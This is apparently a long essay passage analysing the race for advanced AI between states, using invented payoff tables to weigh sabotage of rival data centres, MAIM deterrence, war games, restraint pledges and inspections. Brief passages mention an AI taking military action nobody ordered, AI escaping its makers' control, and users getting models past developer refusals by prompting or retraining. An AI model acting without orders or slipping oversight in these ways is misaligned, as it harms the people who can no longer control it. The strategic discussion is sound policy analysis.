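People also seem to judge cyberattacks less harshly than bombs. In a survey experiment published by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider in 2019, Americans were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against other kinds of attack that did the same damage. If leaders react the same way, a state would run less risk of military retaliation by destroying a data centre's cooling system with software than with a missile.

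There are too few cases to rule out that a small share of attacks would lead to war. If 100 independent attacks produce no war, the true risk per attack could still be as high as 3 per cent. Governments also chose these operations partly because they did not expect them to cause a war, so the record is weak evidence about the operations they rejected as too provocative.

Above all, the victims lost things they could replace or do without. No cyberattack has yet deprived a nuclear power of something it considered vital to its future. A leading state might respond to such a loss far more violently than it did to NotPetya.

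The sabotaged state might also respond less violently, at least at first. A state that expects to gain a decisive advantage within a year has good reason to avoid war until then. If sabotage delayed its project by eight weeks, it could accept the delay, rebuild under heavier guard and retaliate when it was much stronger. Sabotage that ended the project permanently would remove this reason to wait, so the attack that would help the excluded state most is also the most likely to bring immediate retaliation.

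### What players do in war games

War games can explore situations that have never happened, and those about AI look less reassuring than the record of cyber conflict. In the game Intelligence Rising, players act as the leaders of governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 sessions of the game over four years. It reports that AI races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

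In a game described in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI. Katzke and Futerman say such attacks happened regularly. They quote the game's developers, who explain that the state in second place would probably feel justified in attacking because no treaty protected other states' autonomy once the leader's AI was in use. That state is in almost exactly the same position as the excluded state, and the game is the most direct evidence that people in that position will consider an attack.

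The games are still weak evidence. The findings come from the facilitators' experience of the sessions, so they don't give a reliable rate of attack. Players also face no real consequences for starting a war, and a game that lasts an afternoon may encourage them to do something dramatic before it ends.

How aggressively people respond to a crisis in the race for AGI may depend on what they believe about the technology. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants advised the US government during such a crisis. They all received the same scenario, but those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

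### The case that a major war is unlikely

Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak are more optimistic in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, a 2025 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They consider preventive war and five other ways AI could lead to war. A state might see AI as an opportunity for aggression, or find that AI had made aggression easier. Its leaders might start a foreign conflict to distract from unemployment and unrest at home. An AI might take military action that nobody had ordered, or give leaders wrong or overly hawkish advice.

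They conclude that none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. According to RAND's summary, they expect the forces that have restrained conflict in the past to keep working. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions and human oversight limit the damage from mistakes.

A lot of history supports the first of these reasons, including the record of cyber operations. The second is weaker for an excluded state, which may attack because it thinks its rival's AI is about to defeat its nuclear deterrent. Until that happens, though, nuclear weapons protect the leading state too, and the excluded state has to attack while retaliation is still possible. The third reason depends on time, because officials can correct a false report if they have a day to check it, but perhaps not if they have ten minutes.

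Sabotage could also combine several of the six routes. A preventive attack on a data centre might damage the systems that advise the victim's leaders, who would then have to decide on a response with worse information. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, the forum post that applied Fearon's theory to superintelligence, describes the risk of war as significant. That is compatible with calling war "unlikely" if the word means something like one chance in 20, since few governments would knowingly accept a 5 per cent chance of a war between nuclear powers.

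### A crisis over Taiwan

Sabotage would be most dangerous during a crisis that had already begun for other reasons. Taiwan is the obvious candidate for such a crisis, partly because of its chip factories, but also because China claims the island, the United States might defend it, and both countries' armed forces have planned for a war over it for decades.

In February 2024, American security agencies warned that a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, Volt Typhoon, had gained access to the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications companies. They believed it was preparing to disrupt those services in a major crisis or war. China denied any involvement. If a large AI campus lost power during a blockade of Taiwan, American officials could not easily tell whether China wanted to slow down an AI project or to hinder American forces on their way to the Pacific. They might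 have to decide how to respond before they knew, because ships in port and aircraft on the ground would be easy targets if a wider attack followed.

Each step towards war would then be more likely. If the victim retaliated 90 per cent of the time, the attacker answered 80 per cent of those retaliations, and half of those exchanges became a major war, *e* would rise from 0.1 to 0.36. The expected loss from war would be 0.36 × 80 = 28.8, well above the possible gain of 15 from sabotage in the earlier example. A Chinese government that still hoped to avoid fighting the United States would have a strong reason to leave American data centres alone.

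The calculation changes if Beijing believes that war is almost certain. *e* includes only the war risk that sabotage adds, so if the chance of war is already 90 per cent, sabotage can add at most ten percentage points. The total expected loss would then be no more than 12, and the state in the example would attack. If the two countries were already fighting, China would hold back mainly in the hope of keeping the war away from both homelands.

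## Can the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

A threat of sabotage works best when the leading state believes it and stops short of a decisive capability. If the state making the threat has to wreck a data centre, the threat has failed. In the simple two-state game with invented payoffs, the leading state held back when it could see that continuing would lead to sabotage. But in that game the excluded state had no reason to attack a rival that held back. If the excluded state would gain from sabotage even then, holding back would not protect the leading state, and the threat would give it no reason to stop.

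### When each side gains by sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, begins with this less hopeful case. It models the race between the United States and China as a series of games, starting with a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. In the paper's version, the two economies grow fastest if both states cooperate, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other.

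The payoffs below are invented, but they have the same structure. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

| | China refrains | China commits sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| **United States refrains** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **United States commits sabotage** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If China refrains, the United States gets 8 if it commits sabotage and 6 if it also refrains. If China commits sabotage, the United States gets 3 if it does the same and 1 if it refrains. China faces the same choice, so both commit sabotage and each gets 3.

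Root then adds "wonder weapons", which an AGI breakthrough makes possible and which upset the military balance. Suppose a state that sabotages its rival while its own project survives has a 20 per cent chance of gaining such a weapon, worth 10 to it and −10 to its rival. The lone saboteur's payoff rises from 8 to 10, and the victim's falls from 1 to −1. A state now gains 4 from sabotage instead of 2, whatever its rival does.

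Root finds that repeated play makes the competition worse. Repetition usually has the opposite effect in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because players can punish each other later. For example, suppose each state refrains until the other attacks, then commits sabotage in every later round. With the payoffs in the table, a state gets 6 a round if both refrain, while attacking first brings it 8 once and 3 a round after that. It should therefore refrain if it values the next round at least 40 per cent as much as the present one.

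This can happen when a successful attack ends the contest. Suppose a state that attacks a trusting rival has a 60 per cent chance of crippling it permanently and collecting 8 in every later round. Its expected payoff in each of those rounds is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6, the same as from cooperation, and it has already gained an extra 2 in the first round. It therefore does better to attack, however patient it is.

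Root's third addition, preemptive strikes, makes speed matter as well. If a state could get 7 instead of 3 by striking first and disabling its rival's means of attack, each state would try to strike before the other.

Only Root's last addition, risks that build up over time, offers some hope. Root finds that these risks, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI, and AI that does not do what its makers intend, could create the conditions for cooperation. Suppose any sabotage leads to a more careless race, which adds ten percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would lower each state's payoff by 30. Every outcome that involves sabotage is then worth 3 less to each state.

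| | China refrains | China commits sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| **United States refrains** | 6, 6 | −2, 5 |
| **United States commits sabotage** | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

Each state now does best to refrain if it expects the other to refrain. If it expects sabotage, it still does better to attack.

Fear of disaster encourages a government to hold back only if it thinks its own restraint would make the disaster less likely. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why the United States and China are speeding up investment in AI even though both acknowledge that it could cause a global catastrophe. Standard theory predicts that investors facing so much uncertainty would wait. In Tan's model, the catastrophe hurts both players whoever causes it, so it doesn't affect either one's choice between moving first and letting the other do so. Likewise, if the extra risk existed whatever the two states did, every payoff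 in the first table would fall by 3, and both would still commit sabotage.

### A dilemma of trust

Katzke and Futerman think the race is already closer to the second table. In *The Manhattan Trap* they call it a "trust dilemma", in which each state would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will race. Their game models racing rather than sabotage, but the reasoning is similar. A technology powerful enough to be worth racing for could also start a war or escape its makers' control, so even the likely winner might prefer that nobody raced.

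Game theorists call this kind of game a Stag Hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. The game has two equilibria, one in which both hunt the stag and one in which both hunt rabbits. Both hunters prefer the stag, so each will hunt it if sure that the other will too. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, argues that nuclear deterrence has this structure when each side can retaliate after an attack and neither can safely strike first.

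With the payoffs in the second table, a state should refrain from attacking if it thinks its rival is more than 67 per cent likely to do the same. That is a high level of trust for two governments that accuse each other of spying, but inspections and regular talks could help to build it. These measures would make no difference with the payoffs in the first table, because a state would attack even if it were certain that its rival would refrain.

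Leaders' beliefs about winning determine which table applies. A leader who expects victory to be safe and permanent faces something like the Prisoner's Dilemma, while one who fears war or loss of control is in a Stag Hunt. If the two governments disagree, the confident one will attack whatever its rival does, and the more cautious one, knowing this, will attack too.

### How MAIM is supposed to work

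MAIM relies more on fear than on the reassurance that Katzke and Futerman's dilemma calls for. Hendrycks and colleagues reason that if a state racing for dominance loses control of its AI, every other state is in danger, and if it keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy. Either way, the other states have a motive to sabotage the project before it is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues consider such sabotage relatively easy, so they describe MAIM as the situation that the AI superpowers are already in. On this view, governments still have to make the threat stable.

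The escalation ladder starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks on data centres or the services they depend on, and then physical strikes. Beyond those, a state could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want the great powers to make the ladder common knowledge, so that a government does not mistake a limited attack for the start of a war.

They propose other stabilising measures. States would build their largest data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would find ways to check on each other's projects, perhaps with AI inspectors that could report a violation without revealing trade secrets. They would also keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states, which might ignore the threat of sabotage. States that held back could still use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces.

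Moving data centres away from cities can make the threat of sabotage more believable, but it also means that a state needs less evidence before it attacks. If the move cuts the added chance of war in the sabotage condition from 0.1 to 0.05, because fewer civilians would die, the expected loss from sabotage falls from 12 to 8. An excluded state with no AI of its own and no prospect of an offset would then attack if it thought there was more than a 16 per cent chance that its rival would gain and use a decisive capability, down from 24 per cent.

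Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish a state after it acts. Under MAIM, a state has to sabotage its rival's project while the technology is still being developed, and its threat may be worthless once the project succeeds. Losing a data centre is also far less severe than losing a city, which makes the threat of sabotage more credible but less frightening.

The threat of sabotage deters the leading state only if it expects its rival to notice a forbidden project in time, decide to attack it, and succeed. In the two-state game, the leading state got 10 if it pressed on without interference, 2 if it suffered sabotage and 5 if it held back. If it thinks each of the three steps is 85 per cent likely, given that the previous one has happened, it expects sabotage to stop the project 61 per cent of the time. Pressing on then yields about 5.1 on average, slightly more than holding back. If each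 step is 90 per cent likely, sabotage works 73 per cent of the time and pressing on yields only 4.2. Deterrence in this example therefore requires every step to be very likely, and a drop from 90 to 85 per cent in each is enough to make it fail.

Even the motive for sabotage is uncertain. IAPS estimates a probability of about 70 per cent for the first premise of deterring superintelligence, that China will see an American superintelligence as a threat to its power. It expects Chinese leaders to understand the stakes much better as AI improves, but it shares Fearon's doubt that AI could neutralise every nuclear weapon.

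### Agreeing where the line is

A state can comply with a threat only if it knows which actions would trigger the response. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy could point to photographs of missile sites. Wildeford and Delaney warn that within a decade the race for superintelligence could cause confrontations more dangerous than the missile crisis, partly because governments would be much less sure of the rules.

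Hendrycks and Khoja propose a specific red line, fully autonomous AI research, but a laboratory can approach it gradually. If AI does 60 per cent of the research this year, 75 per cent next year and 90 per cent the year after, there may be no particular week when the rival has an obvious reason to attack. Schelling called this kind of advance "salami tactics". Spies may also miss the change, which is the problem Arnold raised.

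Abecassis proposes that states forbid steps that come before a recursion, because the recursion itself might be over too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a slower one. Even if they are right, a government that could not be sure of that would have reason to want the prohibition to start earlier.

An earlier line leaves more time for sabotage but can make the threat less credible, because a project that crosses it is less likely to be dangerous. Suppose that when a project crosses the late line, there is a 90 per cent chance that it will lead to a decisive capability that the leading state will use, but so little time is left that sabotage has only a 20 per cent chance of preventing the loss. The expected gain from sabotage is 0.9 × 0.2 × 100 = 18, which is more than the cost of 12. If the line is instead any very large training run, sabotage has a 50 per cent chance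 of working, but only one run in five is dangerous. The expected gain is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10, which is less than the cost, so the excluded state would not carry out its threat. The leading state could work this out and ignore the early line.

A formal agreement might solve this. At present, a large training run is weak evidence of its owner's intentions, because companies have many commercial reasons to start one. If both governments had agreed to limit the size of training runs, a secret run above the limit would be much more alarming. If that raised the chance of danger from one in five to one in two, the gain from sabotage would be 25, and the threat would be believable again. An early red line therefore needs an agreement more than a late one does, and the states would have to reach that agreement while neither felt desperate.

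### Would the leading state believe the threat?

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised MAIM soon after it appeared. Mazarr has since called MAIM a useful idea but repeated their main objection, that its basic threat is not credible. He thinks neither the United States nor China could carry out the threat without using nuclear weapons.

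If that is true, the sabotage condition implies that the excluded state would do better to wait if an attack would make a major war certain. Suppose the state is 90 per cent sure that its rival will gain and use a decisive capability, and 90 per cent sure that an attack would prevent it. The gain from attacking would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81, but the loss would be at least 84. The conclusion would change only if the state considered domination worse than the war.

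Hendrycks and Khoja respond mainly that superintelligence might let its owner escape nuclear deterrence, so other governments could regard building it as an act of war. This explains why a state might accept terrible risks to stop the project, but it doesn't show that the state could stop it.

The original MAIM paper answers the point about nuclear weapons better by arguing that hackers and insiders could do enough damage on their own. Mazarr and colleagues would have to show that such attacks would fail against a well-defended project. The strikes on Yandex and Amazon were physical, so they do not show how long a covert attack could delay a frontier model's training.

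Covert sabotage has another drawback as a threat. A government can show off a missile, but if it reveals a hidden route into the leading state's network, the leading state will close that route. The government can only hint that it has such a route, which leaves the leading state to guess whether the threat is a bluff. A confident laboratory will be inclined to assume that it is. The government might make its threat more convincing by carrying out a minor act of sabotage, but that would also alert the defenders and anger the leading state.

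Wildeford and Delaney's objection about rebuilding also applies to the threat of sabotage. An excluded state that expects to gain only a few months may decide an attack isn't worth the danger, and the leading state can anticipate this. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument doesn't require every attack to end a project for good, though. The threat could still work if repeated attacks would make the race so slow and expensive that the leading state preferred a settlement. The excluded state would have to be willing to keep attacking while its rival improved its defences and grew angrier.

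Mueller has since helped develop an approach that does not depend on such threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. It presents these measures as a way for the United States to avoid disaster whether or not it wins the race.

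### What a state gets for complying

Threats work badly against a state that expects an attack anyway. In the two-state game, the leading state gets 5 if it holds back and is left alone, but only 1 if it holds back and is sabotaged. With each step at 90 per cent, continuing was worth about 4.2, so holding back is better only if the leading state thinks the chance of its rival attacking anyway is below 21 per cent.

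Mistaken attacks could easily push the risk that high. In an earlier example, a warning sign that was usually right still led to an attack on a harmless project half the time. A leading state that expects such errors has less reason to obey the red line, because obeying it offers poor protection. A more aggressive threat can therefore weaken deterrence if it also makes the excluded state quicker to act on bad evidence.

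Critics of MAIM worry about this kind of instability, and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race raises tensions with or without MAIM. If so, discussing thresholds and escalation ladders in advance might prevent some misunderstandings. But making sabotage official policy can also lead governments to prepare for it. Once a military has teams, targets and a doctrine for sabotage, a leader in a crisis will find it easier to order an attack.

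The excluded state also has to convince the leading state that it won't attack if the leading state complies. If the leading state stops its most advanced research and lets inspectors in, their reports would help the excluded state choose targets. The excluded state could then attack anyway, perhaps because it feared the research would restart in secret, and the leading state would have been safer refusing inspection. Inspectors could reduce this risk if they were able to confirm that a limit holds without revealing a building's layout or defences, but a state with good satellites already knows where the largest buildings are.

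If both states have AI projects, compliance has to protect both of them. While the leading state pauses, its rival could catch up and then cross the line itself. The leading state would want proof that the rival was also holding back, and would want to keep its own means of sabotage in case it wasn't. This is the "mutual" part of MAIM, and it is where a state without an AI project differs most from the superpowers that Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind.

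### Can a state with no AI project join in?

A state with no frontier AI can threaten someone else's project without having one of its own that others could threaten in return. This may make its threat easier to believe. In the earlier comparison of states with no prospect of an offset, only the one with no AI to lose would carry out its threat. The shared vulnerability that is supposed to restrain two competitors with AI also makes each less willing to punish the other.

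The leading state could still threaten to retaliate against the outsider's other assets, and if the outsider stood to lose enough, its advantage would disappear. A country without nuclear weapons would be especially vulnerable, since the leading state could retaliate without risking its own cities. Russia is in a much stronger position than most outsiders because it has a large arsenal and experienced military hackers.

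An outsider also has less to offer in return for restraint. Two AI powers can agree that both will stay below a limit, whereas Russia can promise little beyond leaving American data centres alone. Washington might see that as blackmail and refuse on principle. The outsider could offer concessions on other issues, such as limits on its missiles, but that would be ordinary bargaining, with all its commitment problems.

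Several excluded states may pose a weaker threat of sabotage than one alone. Suppose two such states would each gain 15 from successful sabotage by either one, the attacker alone would lose 12, and a second attack would add nothing. Each would prefer that the other attack. If they use the same strategy and cannot coordinate, each attacks with a probability of 20 per cent in equilibrium, so there is a 64 per cent chance that neither does. A single excluded state with the same payoffs would always attack. China and Russia, for example, might each wait for the other to act while the leading state pressed on.

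Some countries without a frontier laboratory have leverage that does not require an attack. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and Taiwan has TSMC's chip factories. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could try to slow a race by withholding supplies. That would be legal and easy to reverse, but it would work slowly and do little about chips already running. Both countries depend heavily on American protection, so neither is likely to try it against the United States.

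### An American proposal to plan strikes on China

In most of the debate about MAIM, the United States is the state that others might sabotage. *Superpowers and AGI*, published by the think tank CNAS on 27 August 2026, also considers the United States as the saboteur. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific Security Program. The study assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and examines four phases: both superpowers are pursuing it, one is about to get it, only one has it, and both have it.

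In Stokes's view, AGI would bring dominance only if its owner could turn it into wealth, influence or military power, and the attempt might fail or cost too much. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, the options Stokes considers for a "laggard state" include sabotaging the leader's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes suggests that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. This is consistent with the record of past operations, but no past victim lost anything as important as AGI.

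The discussion behind the study's recommended exercise goes further, to military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, possibly before the AGI is finished. At an online event in early September, Stokes said agencies such as the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. In this scenario, the United States would be the excluded state if it could not copy or steal the technology in time, but it would be far better armed than most excluded states.

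According to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, Stokes himself calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, and says that bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, called hitting data centres over their possible future use "the height of recklessness".

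Chinese commentators repeated Hartung's phrase. A headline in Guancha (2026), a Chinese news site, called the idea utterly reckless, and the article objected that the study treats a technology that does not yet exist as a reason to attack civilian infrastructure. A version on Chinese Press, a Chinese-language site in Canada, added that technological competition is no reason to declare war. It acknowledged that a think tank's report is not American policy, but said that discussing such strikes in public makes the atmosphere more hostile. These media commentaries are only weak evidence of what Chinese leaders concluded.

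The proposal is incomplete as a deterrent. It might persuade Beijing that some Americans take the threat seriously, but it doesn't specify what China must avoid doing. Stokes himself describes China's approach to AGI as a messy mixture and says AGI is not the guiding goal for Chinese researchers that it is in Silicon Valley. He also warns that AGI may arrive gradually and invisibly to outsiders. A Chinese company building a large data centre for ordinary customers could then look much like one close to AGI. China might also respond to the threat by hiding its work and hardening its buildings.

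The study recommends some measures that would make a threat less dangerous, including better tracking of AI progress and diplomatic channels for the United States and China to discuss AGI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. If the two governments used it to agree on a visible limit, each would know what it could safely build and what might provoke an attack. Without such a limit, planning for strikes mostly gives China another reason to fear the United States.

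## Can the leading state make sabotage unnecessary?

A leading state can protect its data centres with physical defences and threats, or it can try to remove its rival's reason to attack them. The excluded rival fears what will happen once the AI is ready. The most direct way to reduce that fear is restraint, a credible commitment not to use decisive AI against the survival of other states. In the sabotage condition, restraint lowers *q*, the chance that the leading state gains a decisive capability and uses it.

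Patell and Guest have worked out the idea in the most detail, treating the United States as the leading state. They argue that restraint is in its own interest, since even a war it would probably win would do it great harm. Their measures apply mainly to the government, but private companies build American AI, and rivals may not distinguish between the two. Chinese military researchers who studied AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from Google DeepMind, saw the company's abilities as an extension of American power.

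### A promise and its price

The model adapts an earlier one by Fearon, in which a state tries to show that it is willing to fight. Here the leading state tries to show that it will hold back. It is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival knows only the odds. The game has three steps:

1. The leading state makes a promise and sets a penalty, *m*, that it will pay if it breaks it.
2. The rival sees the promise and either attacks, which ends the game, or waits.
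3. If the rival waited, the leading state gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to dominate.

In the example below, which uses invented numbers, each side loses 12 in an early war. If the leading state dominates the rival, the rival loses 100. An aggressive leading state gains 50 from domination, while a restrained one gains nothing.

| Outcome | Restrained leading state | Aggressive leading state | Rival |
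|---|---|---|---|
| Rival attacks early | −12 | −12 | −12 |
| Rival waits, leading state holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival waits, leading state dominates | −*m* | 50 − *m* | −100 |

If the penalty is 60, an aggressive state keeps its promise, because it gets 0 by doing so and −10 by dominating. The rival can work this out, so it waits. If the penalty is only 30, an aggressive state gains 20 by breaking its promise. Both types therefore keep the promise only if the penalty is at least as large as the value of domination.

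With a penalty of 60, both types make the promise, because the rival would attack a state that stayed silent. The rival learns nothing about which type it faces, but it doesn't need to know.

### Why gestures do not reveal intentions

A restrained state would like to prove its restraint by doing something an aggressive state would refuse to do. Patell and Guest show that no such action exists in the basic model. Suppose only restrained states made the promise. The rival would trust any state that made it and attack any state that didn't, so an aggressive state that stayed silent would lose 12. If it made the promise instead, it would avoid the war and could decide later whether domination was worth the penalty. Its payoff would be at least 0, so it would make the promise too.

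An upfront sacrifice doesn't help either. Suppose the leading state gives up something valuable that it can never recover. A restrained state would sacrifice at most 12 to avoid a war in which it would lose 12. An aggressive state would sacrifice up to 62, because it would also gain 50 later. Any sacrifice too large for the aggressive state would therefore also be too large for the restrained one.

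The types separate in one exceptional case, when an aggressive state would rather fight early than leave its advantage unused, perhaps because it expects its rival to build dangerous AI later. Suppose the penalty for breaking a promise is 65, and the aggressive state gets −12 from an early war, −20 if it promises and holds back, and −15 if it promises and then dominates. It prefers the war, so it makes no promise, and a promise becomes proof of restraint. In general, the penalty must be at least the gain from domination plus the loss from war, and the aggressive state must lose at least as much by holding back as by fighting. This offers little reassurance, since the rival can tell the types apart only because the aggressive one is willing to fight at once.

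### When a restrained state changes

A government that sincerely intends restraint may lose an election, or change its mind as great power comes within reach. If the probability of such a change is *p*, and nothing would then stop the leading state from dominating, the rival's expected loss from waiting is *pV*, where *V* is its loss from domination. Its loss from attacking is *c*, so it waits only if *p* ≤ *c*/*V*, which is the 12 per cent threshold in the earlier example. A small yearly risk can accumulate past this threshold. If the leading state had a 3 per cent chance of turning aggressive each year, the total would be about 11 per cent after four years and 14 per cent after five, so the rival would wait if the project took four years but attack if it took five.

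Patell and Guest use this result to show how a promise that would otherwise work can fail. But a penalty large enough to stop an aggressive state would also stop one that became aggressive later, so changing intentions are a problem when the penalty is too small or a later government could cancel it.

Uncertainty about the technology makes restraint easier. Suppose the rival sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the leading state will get one if it is, and a 60 per cent chance that it would then use it to dominate. The overall chance of domination is 15 per cent, slightly above the threshold. The leading state would only have to lower the last figure from 60 to 48 per cent to prevent an attack. Several weak measures together might achieve that, and they would have to last only until the rival caught up or found other protection.

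### Promises, laws and rules for models

The simplest penalty for breaking a promise is a loss of reputation. American voters, however, might not punish a president for deceiving a rival, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a state with a decisive advantage may no longer need their cooperation. Holding regular talks and appointing officials with long records of caution would at least help the rival notice a change in intentions.

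Congress could make a surprise attack harder to order. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who uses force without congressional approval must report to Congress within 48 hours and normally stop within 60 days. In 2011, the Obama administration argued that American air strikes in Libya did not amount to "hostilities", so the 60-day limit did not apply. Patell and Guest suggest a law that would require the president to consult Congress before using force against another state, but they warn that its wording would matter. A similar bill in 2014 covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and were likely to last more than a week. An attack by AI-directed weapons might meet neither condition.

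The rules for telling Congress about covert action also have loopholes. The president can sometimes tell only eight senior members, or tell the intelligence committees afterwards "in a timely fashion", a phrase that presidents and Congress have interpreted differently. Congress could replace that phrase with a fixed deadline. New rules specifically for AI weapons, however, might convince a rival that such weapons are on the way.

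Developers could also write respect for other states' sovereignty into the specifications that shape a model's behaviour. An owner could not use a model to dominate other states if it always refused to help. But users often get models to do things their developers forbade, and anyone with the weights can cheaply train a model to stop refusing. To rely on such refusals, the rival would have to check every model it knew about and make sure that no secret one existed.

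Even a model that obeyed the rule could invent sensors or materials that armed forces later turned into weapons. It could also help to build a successor without the rule. Developers could try to make the rule permanent by having each model pass it on to its successor, but they might then be unable to correct a model that had learned the wrong goals. A permanent rule would better protect the rival from the leading state, but it would put both states at greater risk from the AI itself.

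### Forfeits and locked weapons

Patell and Guest also describe stronger measures, which they consider speculative and very unlikely to win American approval today. The leading state could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If the leading state broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The chips could stay abroad indefinitely because their owner could still use them, whereas a cash deposit would have to be returned eventually, and an aggressive state could wait for its money before attacking.

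The chips would bind the aggressive state in the example only if they were worth at least 50 to it after AI had made it much richer. The leading state might also try to recover them by force, although it would have to surprise the host and the rival at the same time. In the model, a leading state that puts up such a forfeit loses it if the rival attacks anyway. With a forfeit of 60, it would lose 72 in an early war instead of 12. Chips in a small country may also be easier to attack. Iran, for example, struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf.

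Another idea is a weapon that cannot strike first. It would be a version of the "active shields" that the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1986, with locks that open only after an enemy attack. The rival would need to know that the locks were genuine and covered most of the arsenal, and that the owner could not open them by faking an attack. The owner would worry that an enemy could keep the weapons locked by hiding a real attack. A missile that shut down whenever it entered the rival's airspace would need a much simpler lock, but it would be useless for retaliation.

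A leading state could instead arrange to punish itself automatically, for example with a switch that would cut power to its military data centres if it struck first. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal worked similarly. If a participant reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But a rival that could forge the signal that triggers the switch could cripple the leading state's defences.

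Patell and Guest hope that several measures together would be convincing even if each is weak alone. Combining them would work better if they failed independently, but a government set on domination might ignore its reputation, repeal the law and retrain its models all at once. Chips held abroad are more reassuring in this respect, because another government would have to give them back.

### A stake in the leader's success

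The leading state can also give its rival something to lose. Suppose it supplies the excluded state with medicines and AI services worth 4, and an attack would end the supply. In the standard example, the excluded state would then lose 16 from sabotage instead of 12. That is more than the 15 it would gain, so it waits. In a strategy summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, RAND recommends that the United States invest in sharing the benefits of AI.

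Such benefits help most when the decision is close. If the feared loss were 300 instead of 100, the gain from sabotage would be 45, and the benefits would have to be worth at least 33. The excluded state would also ask whether the benefits would continue once the leading state no longer feared sabotage. Powell's commitment problem therefore makes benefits delivered early worth more than larger ones promised for later.

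Keeping AI capabilities balanced would reassure the excluded state more fully, because that state would not have to rely on the leading state's intentions. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The scenario also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", so it does not rely on balance alone to keep the peace.

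Governments could also agree to limit or pause the most dangerous work. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a pause would serve each state's own interests. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe for everyone. In a much simpler version with invented odds, a state has a 50 per cent chance of eventually winning if both states pause and an 80 per cent chance if it alone races. Winning is worth 1 and losing 0.

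- Pausing is worth 0.5.
- Racing is worth 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, minus 15 per cent of the harm from a catastrophe.

The state should pause if it puts that harm above 1.2, slightly more than the value of winning. If the loser received benefits worth 0.3, this threshold would fall to 0.54. Sharing benefits therefore makes a pause easier to agree on, which fits Roussel and colleagues' finding that a smaller advantage for the winner leaves more room for a pause.

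They also find that the leader might pause because it fears a catastrophe, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. China could race in this way, since it has advanced laboratories of its own. The leading state would therefore want to inspect its rival too.

### Inspections that help an attacker

Any limit needs some way to catch cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections thorough enough to detect a violation may also reveal information that helps the inspecting state win a war. If inspections revealed nothing of military value, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could safely let inspectors see everything.

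Suppose the leading state gains 30 if it secretly exceeds a limit on training runs and loses 20 if inspectors catch it. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 60 per cent. But the inspectors also learn where the cables, cooling systems and guards are. Suppose sabotage has a 20 per cent chance of success without inspections, and that this rises by five percentage points for every ten-point rise in the chance of detection. In the standard example, the excluded state attacks once its chance of success is above 40 per cent, which happens when the chance of detection is above 40 per cent. With these numbers, no inspection scheme can both deter cheating and prevent an attack.

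Either of two changes would make a deal possible. If inspectors learned half as much about the building's defences, the leading state could allow up to an 80 per cent chance of detection, and a deal would work with any chance from 60 to 80 per cent. A convincing limit would also give the excluded state less to fear. If it cut *q* from 0.3 to 0.2, sabotage would be worthwhile only above a 60 per cent chance of success, and the leading state could again allow up to an 80 per cent chance of detection, even if inspectors learned as much as before.

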